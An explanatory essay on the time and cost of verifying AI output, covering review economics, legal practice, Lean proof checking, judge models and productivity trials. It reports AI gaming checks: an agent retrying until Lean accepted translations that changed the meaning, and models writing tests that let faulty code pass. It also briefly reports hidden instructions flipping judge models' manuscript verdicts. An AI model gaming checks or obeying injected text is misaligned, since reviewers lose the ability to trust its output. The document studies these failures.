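Checking is much faster when each claim links to the passage that supports it. Suppose a memo makes 40 claims. If comparing each claim with its linked passage takes 30 seconds, checking the memo takes 20 minutes. If the reviewer must first find a source, at three minutes per claim, checking takes two hours, twice as long as doing the whole task alone. With links to long PDFs, the time falls somewhere in between. The reviewer still has to read the linked source, because a model can cite a real source that doesn't support the claim.

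An error also takes more work to find and fix when later results depend on it. A reviewer can correct a wrong date without touching the rest. But if a financial forecast starts from a wrong growth rate, every later figure is wrong too, even though the arithmetic is correct. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check the assumptions as well as the arithmetic, which raises V. Repairing it means recalculating the forecast, which raises R.

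Sometimes a reviewer can judge the output only by redoing the work. If a model reports that it found no precedent against a client's position, the reviewer can be sure only by searching again. Review then takes about as long as doing the work without the model (V ≈ H), so even a perfect model saves no time. The second search may still be worth doing for accuracy, as a second opinion often is in medicine.

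### Why fewer errors may not mean less checking

If a reviewer must check every claim, V depends on the number of claims, not on how many are wrong. Suppose a new model cuts the share of faulty drafts from 30% to 3%. In the original example, with 20 minutes of checking, average repair time falls from 12 minutes to about one, and the total falls from 37 minutes to 26. A perfect model would only reduce the total to 25. As long as someone spends 20 minutes checking, no model can make the work more than 2.4 times as fast.

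Reviewers who may choose how long to check can gain more from a better model. Lijo uses the mathematics of searching for a hidden object to work out how long they should spend. Suppose that finding an error takes κ (kappa) minutes on average, and that the chance of not having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking then prevents an average loss of p × e^(−V/κ) × L/κ minutes. The reviewer should stop when that falls to one minute, which happens at

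V = κ × ln(p × L/κ).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 and a missed error takes up 600 minutes. Repairing it would have taken 10 of those even if the reviewer had caught it, so L is 590. The reviewer should check for about 18 minutes if 30% of drafts are faulty and about 6 minutes if 3% are. Each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts the recommended checking time by 11.5 minutes. Once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty, checking takes more time than it saves.

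The share of finished work that contains an error stays at 0.85% over this whole range, because reviewers check a better model's work less. So a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough to use unchecked. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy. If κ falls by half, so does the share of errors that get through.

This result depends on strong assumptions, including that a draft contains at most one important error and that the reviewer knows how often drafts are faulty. Lijo tested the theory on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine figures. When told the true error rate, the model nearly always checked either nothing or everything, instead of adjusting gradually as the formula predicts.

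The theory's prediction about misplaced trust held up better. When Lijo told the reviewer, an AI model, that 3% of drafts were faulty and the true figure was 30%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, but in none when it knew the true rate. Based on the times given in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later losses. This was a small test of one model, so the numbers don't apply to people, though the pattern resembles automation bias.

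Trusting a model less also takes more time, and reviewers can only learn how far to trust it by checking its work. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty, someone has to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find nothing wrong. Strictly speaking, they should start again when the developer releases a new model.

### Checking everything, a sample or the flagged drafts

A firm with a hundred such tasks can check every draft, a random sample, or only those that a program flags as doubtful. Suppose that 30 of the 100 drafts are faulty and that a 20-minute check catches a faulty draft 90% of the time. Suppose also that the program flags 40 drafts, including 24 of the faulty ones. Without the model, the tasks would take 100 hours.

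| Strategy | Drafts checked | Faulty drafts missed | Total hours if a missed error costs 1 hour | Total hours if it costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 30 | 58 | 328 |
| Random sample | 20 | 24.6 | 60 | 281 |
| Flagged drafts only | 40 | 8.4 | 50 | 126 |
| Full review | 100 | 3 | 65 | 92 |

Checking only the flagged drafts is best when a missed error wastes an hour. When a missed error wastes ten hours, using the model is better than doing the tasks without it only if experts check every draft.

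Random sampling is never the cheapest way to remove errors. Checking a fifth of the drafts takes a fifth of the effort and catches a fifth of the errors that full review would catch. So the firm should check every draft if checking a typical one is worthwhile, and none otherwise. But a sample does let the firm estimate how often the drafts are faulty. It can also expose a mistake that affects the whole batch, such as an out-of-date tax rate, in time for the firm to reject the batch.

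Flags help only if they mark the drafts that contain errors. If this program had picked its 40 drafts at random, they would have contained about 12 of the faulty drafts, and reviewers would have missed 19 in all. Reviewers may also be less careful with unflagged drafts, as the breast-screening readers were when software failed to flag a cancer. A firm that relies on flags should also check a random sample of the unflagged drafts.

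### OpenAI's estimate for professional work

The best-known figures on the cost of review come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), which collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare models' work with the professionals' own. On the 220 tasks used for these estimates, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and the experts preferred its draft 39% of the time.

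The expert takes 404 minutes to do the task by hand and GPT-5 takes 4.5, so GPT-5 alone is about 90 times as fast. If the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the draft and redoes the whole task by hand in the 61% of cases where it falls short, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. The table compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model. A figure below 1 means that using the model is worse than working without it.

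| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts that experts preferred | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| Speed gain, draft alone | 327× | 90× |
| Speed gain, one try with review | 0.87× | 1.12× |
| Speed gain, repeated tries with review | 0.46× | 1.39× |
| Cost gain, draft alone | 5,172× | 474× |
| Cost gain, one try with review | 0.90× | 1.18× |
| Cost gain, repeated tries with review | 0.53× | 1.63× |

The calculation for repeated tries assumes that every new draft has the same chance of success, which is optimistic if the model fails on some tasks every time. But Patwardhan and colleagues note that experts would learn to write better prompts and review faster.

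The estimates are probably too low in one respect, because they treat any draft that loses to the expert's version as worthless. Other experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing drafts rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic, and most often judged a draft acceptable but weaker. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes and the work would go 2.2 times as fast. Lijo puts the possible range at 1.12 to 3.56 times as fast, where the upper figure assumes that no draft needs repair.

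The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch everything. About 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or nearly 2% of all its drafts, were catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis. If reviewers missed half of those, the average saving of 44 minutes per task would disappear once each missed mistake led to more than about 80 hours of lost time. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

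Models have improved a lot since then. According to Towards AI's *TAI #183*, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human expert in 70.9% of comparisons. With that figure and the same drafting and review times, one try with review would be about 1.7 times as fast as working alone, although this counts ties as successes. The test that Artificial Analysis now runs on these tasks ranks models against one another, so its scores can't be used to update the estimate. If review still took 109 minutes, even an instant, perfect model would make the work at most 3.7 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from faster or less frequent review.

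### The verification-value paradox in law

Some lawyers think that checking already uses up most of what AI saves them. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. His reasons are that AI is disconnected from reality and not transparent, and that lawyers have overriding duties of honesty and must not mislead the court.

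Those duties do make V hard to reduce. A lawyer can't justify unchecked citations to a judge by saying that the model gets 99.5% of citations right. For work that goes to court, someone has to check every citation, however good the model is.

It is less clear why V should rise as the model becomes more efficient. In the running example, if prompting takes one minute instead of five, the lawyer saves four minutes and has no more to check. Yuvaraj's explanation, in The Lawyer Mag's *Lawyers should weigh possible reputational cost of AI use*, is that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients. That is a good reason to check important work carefully, but a faster first draft doesn't make a document more important. The argument works better for volume, since a lawyer who produces three times as many drafts has three times as many to check.

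Some of the checking is also work the lawyer would have done anyway. Suppose the task takes 60 minutes without the model, including 25 minutes reading cases before citing them. With the model, the lawyer still reads the cases and perhaps spends another 10 minutes checking the rest of the draft. V is then 35 minutes and the total is 52, a saving of 8 minutes.

Yuvaraj presents the verification-value paradox as a hypothesis in University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner objects that the paradox is not backed by new empirical evidence, and that lawyers use AI for particular parts of a file, not for everything. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) ties the amount of checking to the stakes, with light checking for low-stakes tasks and heavy checking for core legal work.

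That narrower version is easier to defend. A chronology with a page reference for every event is quick to check and may save a lot of time, while a memo on an unsettled point of law may save none. According to Above the Law, Yuvaraj also concludes that people "grossly" overestimate AI's net value to legal practice. Establishing that would require measuring how long checking takes across many kinds of legal work.

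### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. For verification, they use the formula

cost to verify = w × t / S.

Here S is the reviewer's experience and w is their wage, which rises with experience. The feedback time, t, is how long it takes to find out whether the output was right. It may be milliseconds for an error in a computer program and years for an investment in a startup.

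A firm will automate a task if automation costs less than a worker's wage, and it can afford to check the result if checking costs less than its verification budget. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall into what Catalini, Hui and Wu call the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect the zone to grow because firms can add computing power much faster than they can add experienced people.

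Hiring more experienced reviewers doesn't necessarily make review cheaper. If a reviewer with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease" and expect firms to move from full review to sampling and automated tests as output grows. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that companies often ship code that nobody has fully reviewed.

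Their most distinctive argument is about where future reviewers will come from. Juniors learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that gives routine tasks to AI also removes the training. In the formula, experience grows at the rate

δ × E^γ × P^(1−γ) − d × S.

E is time spent in education and P is time spent in practice. The constant δ (delta) sets how fast people learn, γ (gamma) is the weight on theory, between 0 and 1, and d is the rate at which experience fades. Because E and P are multiplied, education can't fully replace practice, and people who don't practice gain no new experience. If γ is one half, cutting practice to a quarter halves the new experience gained.

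As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite research showing that early-career employment in jobs exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed jobs. This is consistent with their argument but doesn't show that the next generation will be worse at checking. The accounting test shows why the problem could be hard to avoid, since an employer has little reason to pay juniors for work that AI does faster and more accurately, unless it counts the expense as training. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini proposes simulated practice instead, in which people work through realistic cases and unusual failures with quick feedback.

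Catalini and colleagues don't calibrate their theory with data. They leave the main parameters as symbols and only sketch several extensions, so the formulas give the direction of each factor's effect but not the size of the gap or how fast it will grow. The prediction that the gap will widen also follows largely from assuming that computing power will keep growing faster than human capacity. If tools shortened the feedback time fast enough, the gap could shrink. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools would help, but warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. How much those shared blind spots would weaken the check is also an assumption.

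Multiplying the wage by the feedback time is also questionable, because reading an investment plan may take a day even if nobody knows for ten years whether the investment was good. Catalini and colleagues justify the formula by saying that the reviewer remains responsible for the outcome throughout. The cost of being wrong is real, but a firm needs to count it separately from the time spent checking, because faster review reduces only the checking time.

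### When the recipient pays

When a sender skips the check, the recipients may have to do it instead. In the running example, an unchecked draft takes its sender five minutes. If it goes to ten colleagues and each spends 20 minutes checking it, the total is 205 minutes, before any repairs. Had the sender checked and repaired it first, the work would have taken 37 minutes in all, so the sender saved 32 minutes while the colleagues spent 200.

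*AI Debt* (2026) compares this with borrowing, except that someone else, such as a judge, teacher, manager or client, often has to make up the time saved. A court can sometimes make the sender bear the cost, as in the Oregon winery case. A colleague who spends an afternoon correcting someone else's report usually has no such remedy.

Some recipients can't check at all. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit about using AI for legal advice, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other users to assess the advice before they acted on it. Most accounts didn't mention any checking, though people may check without saying so. People without legal training would need the most time to check properly.

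People check work less before sending it on when others bear the loss from missed errors. In Lijo's example, 30% of drafts are faulty and each missed error leads to a loss of 600 minutes. A reviewer who bears the whole loss should check for about 18 minutes, which leaves errors in 0.85% of the finished work. A reviewer who bears only a tenth of it should stop after five and a half minutes, which leaves errors in 10%. Stopping earlier saves the reviewer about 13 minutes per task on checking and repairs, but it adds an average of 55 minutes of later losses, mostly for other people.

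Penalties can correct this. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers keep checking because sanctions and malpractice claims make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. The growing number of court decisions on invented citations shows that penalties don't deter everyone. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) holds that the expected penalty must equal the damage to others for the incentive to be right. If an error does $1,000 of damage and has a one in ten chance of being traced to the sender, the penalty has to be $10,000. The judge in the Oregon case went beyond the usual fines for a similar reason.

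## Which outputs can be checked by machine instead

If a person has to check every output, checking limits how much time a model can save. A program can do some of that checking in seconds, and fluent prose does not affect its results. But each kind of program can detect only a narrow set of errors, so a reviewer still has to check for the rest. The table lists these checks from strongest to weakest.

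| Check | What goes in | What a pass shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | The proof establishes the statement | A statement with the wrong meaning |
| Software tests | A program, sample inputs and expected results | The program gives those results on those inputs | Faults on all other inputs |
| Citation or quotation lookup | A reference or quotation, and a database | The work exists, or contains the words | A real source that doesn't support the claim |
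| Comparison with a document | An output and its source | The output agrees with the source | Errors in the source, and often omissions |
| Repeated answers | One question, asked several times | The model answers consistently | Consistent errors |
| Second model as judge | An output and grading instructions | Another model found no fault | Errors that both models make |

### Proofs and what they prove

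Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules, so it should reject an invented step, however convincing it looks.

The kernel is also software, and it has had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check. The proof also passed a week-old version of a second, independently written kernel, which had a different bug. The developers had a fix an hour after the bug report. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel's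 checking method is consistent. This risk is now small for anyone who runs all the kernels, because a false proof would have to pass every one.

It is much easier to prove the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible Lean version that accidentally allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, because Lean rejects any attempt to prove a false statement.

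A translation error that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. One theorem in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) guarantees that a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest point, a single x where the function is at least as large as at every y. If a translator swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y", the statement becomes "for every y there is an x where the function is at least as large", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. In a pilot study, 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

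*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem on 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by an agent built on GPT-5.2, but human reviewers found that at least 54 of the 227 (24%) passed with the wrong meaning. When the agent could see Lean's error messages and try again, it produced many more translations that Lean accepted, but nearly half of the extra ones failed a test of meaning. So a model that retries until its output passes a check may still not have done the task.

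In October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. The Xena Project found that for about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume so. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, object that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument, but it doesn't undermine the theorem if the formal statement is right, since any valid proof of that statement is enough.

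Even with these gaps, Lean can save an expert a lot of reading. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, while the statement needs only a few. The saving is smaller when the statement depends on long definitions. A company called Axiom has a Lean proof of one of the longest theorems in mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups, and the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines.

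### Tests, lookups and comparisons

Most software has no formal proof, so developers run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. This reliably exposes a call to an invented function if a test runs that call, but subtler mistakes can survive. Suppose a model writes a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. It passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2025 but fails for 2100, which is not a leap year. The program is wrong about three years in every 400, so a test of 100 random years has only a 53% chance of including one of them.

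A programmer who knows the calendar would test 2100 first, because it is divisible by four but is not a leap year. Good tests, like good review, depend on knowing where errors are likely. If the model that wrote the program also writes the tests, they may wrongly require 366 days in 2100, and the faulty program will pass.

A program can check a reference by searching a database for the work and comparing its title, authors and year with the citation. Checking only that a link opens is not enough, as the NeurIPS papers showed. Databases also have gaps, so a person should look at any reference the program can't find. A program can check a quotation by searching the source for the exact words. That would probably have caught many of the altered quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book, if he had the sources in electronic form.

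Authors can run these lookups before they submit, and some journals want to give them a strong reason to. *Academic Publishing in the Age of Generative AI* (Hanneke, Hering and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in an information systems journal, proposes that one probably hallucinated reference should be enough to reject a paper without review.

Looking up citations is far less effective at catching real sources that don't support the claim than at catching invented sources. When models could search the web, unsupportive sources were the more common of the two faults on HalluHard's research questions.

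Comparison with a supplied document works best when the output should repeat the document exactly. Hanneke and colleagues cite a test of 19 models in which even the leading models silently corrupted about 25% of a document's content over long series of delegated tasks. An ordinary file-comparison program lists every change between two versions, so it would show this corruption, though a person has to decide which changes were intended.

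A summary is harder to check because its wording should differ from the source. The program has to decide whether a passage supports a sentence, and developers usually give that job to another language model, which can make mistakes, as HalluHard's judge did. A summary can also leave out the one clause in a contract that matters, even if every sentence in it passes.

If there is no document to check against, the system must first find the evidence. Prokopenko, Sundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Velocity–Capacity Constraint Using Generative AI and LLM Architectures*, describe a newsroom in wartime Ukraine that uses a model to sort claims, retrieve evidence and combine it under human oversight. They conclude that such systems can process more claims but also risk hallucinating.

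### Asking again

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy. A program asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "15 June" and "15-06" count as the same answer. It then computes

H = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. The three dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday produce an H of ln 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible value for three answers. Had the model given the same wrong date three times, H would have been zero, exactly as for a correct answer.

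The consistency remedy tested on SimpleQA uses the same idea. It removed most of GPT-5's wrong answers but can't catch an error that the model repeats. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions from a difficult science test. When they chose the same wrong option, their confidence was high, averaging about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. All four models in the study got the same six questions wrong. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, but the results suggest that asking another company's model won't always expose a repeated error.

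### A second model as judge

A model can grade any text, including work that no other program can check. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether Lean translations preserved the original meaning, and passed a translation only if both models approved it and Lean accepted it. On a random sample, this rule matched the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases (91.5%).

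That figure looks better than the judges' catch rate because most of the translations were good. The judges caught four of the six mistranslations in the sample that Lean had accepted, and they also rejected three good translations. Gemini, the second judge, added little, since it approved 98.7% of what GPT-5.2 approved across all the systems tested.

False alarms become the main problem as models improve. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54, but a closer review found real errors in only 4. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did that review, so Opus was partly checking its own work. If the review is right, this is good news about the newer models, at least on textbook material. But an expert who had to settle every rejection would read 54 translations to find the 4 with errors.

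A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that two models judge a set of false claims, and that p₁ and p₂ are the shares each wrongly accepts. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are unrelated, both accept only 0.5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found an average correlation of 0.25 between the written verdicts of 15 open models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. With that correlation, both models would accept 2.1% of false claims, over four times as many.

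In the worst comparison, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Using models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim, because that depended more on each model's own error rate. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find these shared errors from the models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it rated the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar data but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets, where guessing at random would get 50%.

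Adding more models doesn't solve this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the ones that were right. More accurate models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a public collection of test results, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and this share rose with the models' accuracy.

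Instructions hidden in a text can also change the grade a judge model gives it. Hanneke and colleagues cite an experiment in which such instructions changed models' reviews of scientific manuscripts from rejection to acceptance more than 90% of the time.

### A correct proof about encryption

Results Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 show what experts still have to do after a machine has checked the reasoning. An internal version of Claude had produced four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data using problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattice cryptography because they are meant to withstand future quantum computers. One paper described a new quantum attack on the type of lattice both standards use, and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’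 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare.

The papers came with Lean proofs. Lean established that the results follow from their formal statements, and AI models compared those statements with the papers. Three independent researchers also confirmed the attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). But a bank that uses ML-KEM needs to know whether its data is safe, which the theorem doesn't establish.

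The reason lies in what the theorem measures. For lattices with a fixed number of structured components, the running time of the attack is

n^O(log n)

where n is the size of each component. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor in the exponent. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, n is 256. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, the attack would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, a number that ordinary supercomputers can manage. If the missing constant were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, which no computer could ever perform. The theorem would be equally true in both cases.

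A newly formed panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), received the results two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the standards and under assumptions that favour the attacker. Older attacks take far fewer operations and are still far beyond practical reach. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would take.

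The panel's advice also depended on things outside the theorem. It expected researchers to improve the attack, though not necessarily enough to threaten the new standards. It still recommended moving to them, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources, and it recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics.

Machine checking had settled whether the mathematics was correct, but people still had to decide how to respond. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because rushing to change keys was more likely to expose their data than the attack was. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to move to them faster.

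### Twice as many papers to judge

Machine-checked proofs don't reduce the number of results that people have to assess, and AI is making results much easier to produce. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. If the 99 members of the programme committee did all the reading and each paper had three readers, each member would have about 50 papers, instead of the 24 they would have with 800 submissions.

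According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Lean could confirm such a proof, but the committee must also choose which results deserve a place at the conference and find speakers who can answer questions about them. It now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video of an author explaining each paper. Reviewers may use language models to help check correctness, but must evaluate the work themselves.

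According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video requirement moves some of the work back to the authors, since someone who doesn't understand a proof must learn it before explaining it. But reviewers could also reject a correct and important result because its author presented it badly.

AI isn't the only cause of reviewer overload. At the journal that published Hanneke and colleagues' editorial, submissions rose from 302 in 2020 to 602 in 2025, while the number of reviewers fell from 288 to 270. Submissions were already growing before ChatGPT, partly because the field and the journal had become more popular.

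### Where the expert's load falls

Machine checking saves the most time when a person can write a specification for correct output that is much shorter than the output. For example, a few rules can cover the conversion of ten thousand records to a new format. Other examples are matching payments to invoices, checking a bibliography, and writing code for a precise and well-tested specification. The expert reads the rules and looks into the failures. In the break-even calculation, checking time then depends mainly on the length of the specification, so it hardly grows when the model produces ten times as much.

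Machine checking saves little work when specifying a correct output would mean doing the task itself. Nobody can specify in advance what makes a diagnosis right for a patient with ambiguous symptoms, or which growth rate a forecast should assume. A program can check the forecast's arithmetic, but not whether the assumed growth rate is right.

A machine can check only part of a court brief. Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes to confirm that the cases and quotations are real, and 30 to read the cases and judge whether they support the argument. A lookup program can do the first check and save the lawyer five minutes. But if the lawyer skips the second check because the program found no errors, the brief is less safe than it would have been without the program.

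## What productivity studies show once checking is counted

The break-even calculation shows when checking would cancel out the time a model saves, but how often this happens has to be measured. Published results range from large time savings to a net loss of time, partly because researchers stop timing at different points.

Suppose a memo takes an hour to write without an LLM. With one, the writer drafts it in 10 minutes and spends another 20 checking it. The next day a colleague finds a mistake, which takes the writer 15 minutes to fix. Someone who timed only the draft would report a time saving of 83%. Including the check reduces the saving to 50%, and including the repair as well reduces it to 25%.

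### Office writing with no facts to check

Noy and Zhang (2023) reported one of the best-known time savings in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, to write things like press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Half of them could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for their second task. People without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. People with it took 11 minutes (40%) less, and experienced professionals who did not know which group the work came from graded theirs 18% higher.

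Hardly anyone in the ChatGPT group did much checking. A third said they submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who edited were active for only about three minutes after pasting in the text, and people who spent longer did not get better grades. This was sensible because the tasks did not require precise facts. Noy and Zhang say that requiring them would have made the tasks feel artificial or cost too much in fact-checking, and they expect checking to reduce the savings in real jobs.

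Their 40% saving therefore applies only when checking takes almost no time. With the same figures, a writer could spend up to 11 minutes checking before the model stopped saving time. That is plenty for a tactful email, but in a report without linked sources, where each claim takes three minutes to check, it covers fewer than four claims.

The participants' later experience also suggests that the trial tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well. Users rated its usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 during the experiment and 3.7 in their own jobs two weeks later. Many of those who didn't find it useful at work said it lacked knowledge specific to their company or customers.

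### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) studied how the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 creative, analytical and writing tasks, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 did them well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about a third better.

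The rest had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply pasted in the material.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a lesson on prompting |
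|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Time per correct recommendation | 45 minutes | 44 minutes | 44 minutes |

The last row divides the average time by the share of correct recommendations. By that measure, the time saving of 18% to 30% almost disappears, even before counting the damage from acting on wrong advice. The AI users' answers were also more coherent, so a client would have had less reason to doubt them.

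These consultants were about 23% less likely to be right than the group without AI. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 19%, but that is the gap in percentage points.

The lesson on prompting did not help on this task. Consultants who received it were right less often than those who only had GPT-4, although that difference could be due to chance. This result counts against blaming hallucination on poor prompts, because consultants who had learned to write better prompts still accepted a wrong answer.

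Neither experiment shows what models can do now, and a current model might well solve the brand case. The consultants' behaviour is more likely to be the same today. The two sets of tasks looked similarly hard to these professionals, and many could not tell when to distrust the model.

### Developers who thought they were faster

METR's 2025 trial with software developers is more useful for this question because it counted the time spent checking and repairing AI output. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature, averaging over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the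 code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

A colleague usually reviewed each task after the developer finished it. The recorded time included making any changes the colleague asked for, but not the colleague's own time.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

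Screen recordings help explain the extra time. When AI was allowed, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing and cleaning up would take about 11 of those 119 minutes, and waiting about 5. If the output had needed no review or cleanup, the task would still have taken about 108 minutes.

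So checking was a large part of the slowdown but cannot explain all of it. The 9% probably understates the time lost to unreliable output, since the researchers recorded testing and debugging separately. Developers also lost time on output they never used. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and one reported wasting at least an hour on an attempt with AI before doing the task by hand. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and over half often had to make major changes.

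The other likely causes have less to do with checking. These developers knew their code so well that a model had little to add, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge they relied on, such as which odd-looking line had to stay to support older data. They also kept using AI when it was slowing them down, apparently because they believed it was helping. Becker, Rush and colleagues mostly quote complaints about edits in the wrong place, unwanted changes and poor style, which are real faults but not hallucinations in the usual sense.

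Earlier coding trials had found that AI saved time. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, wrote a basic web server 56% faster than those without it. Automatic tests did much of the checking by showing them whether the program worked. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 96 Google engineers, estimated that AI cut the time spent on a single complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

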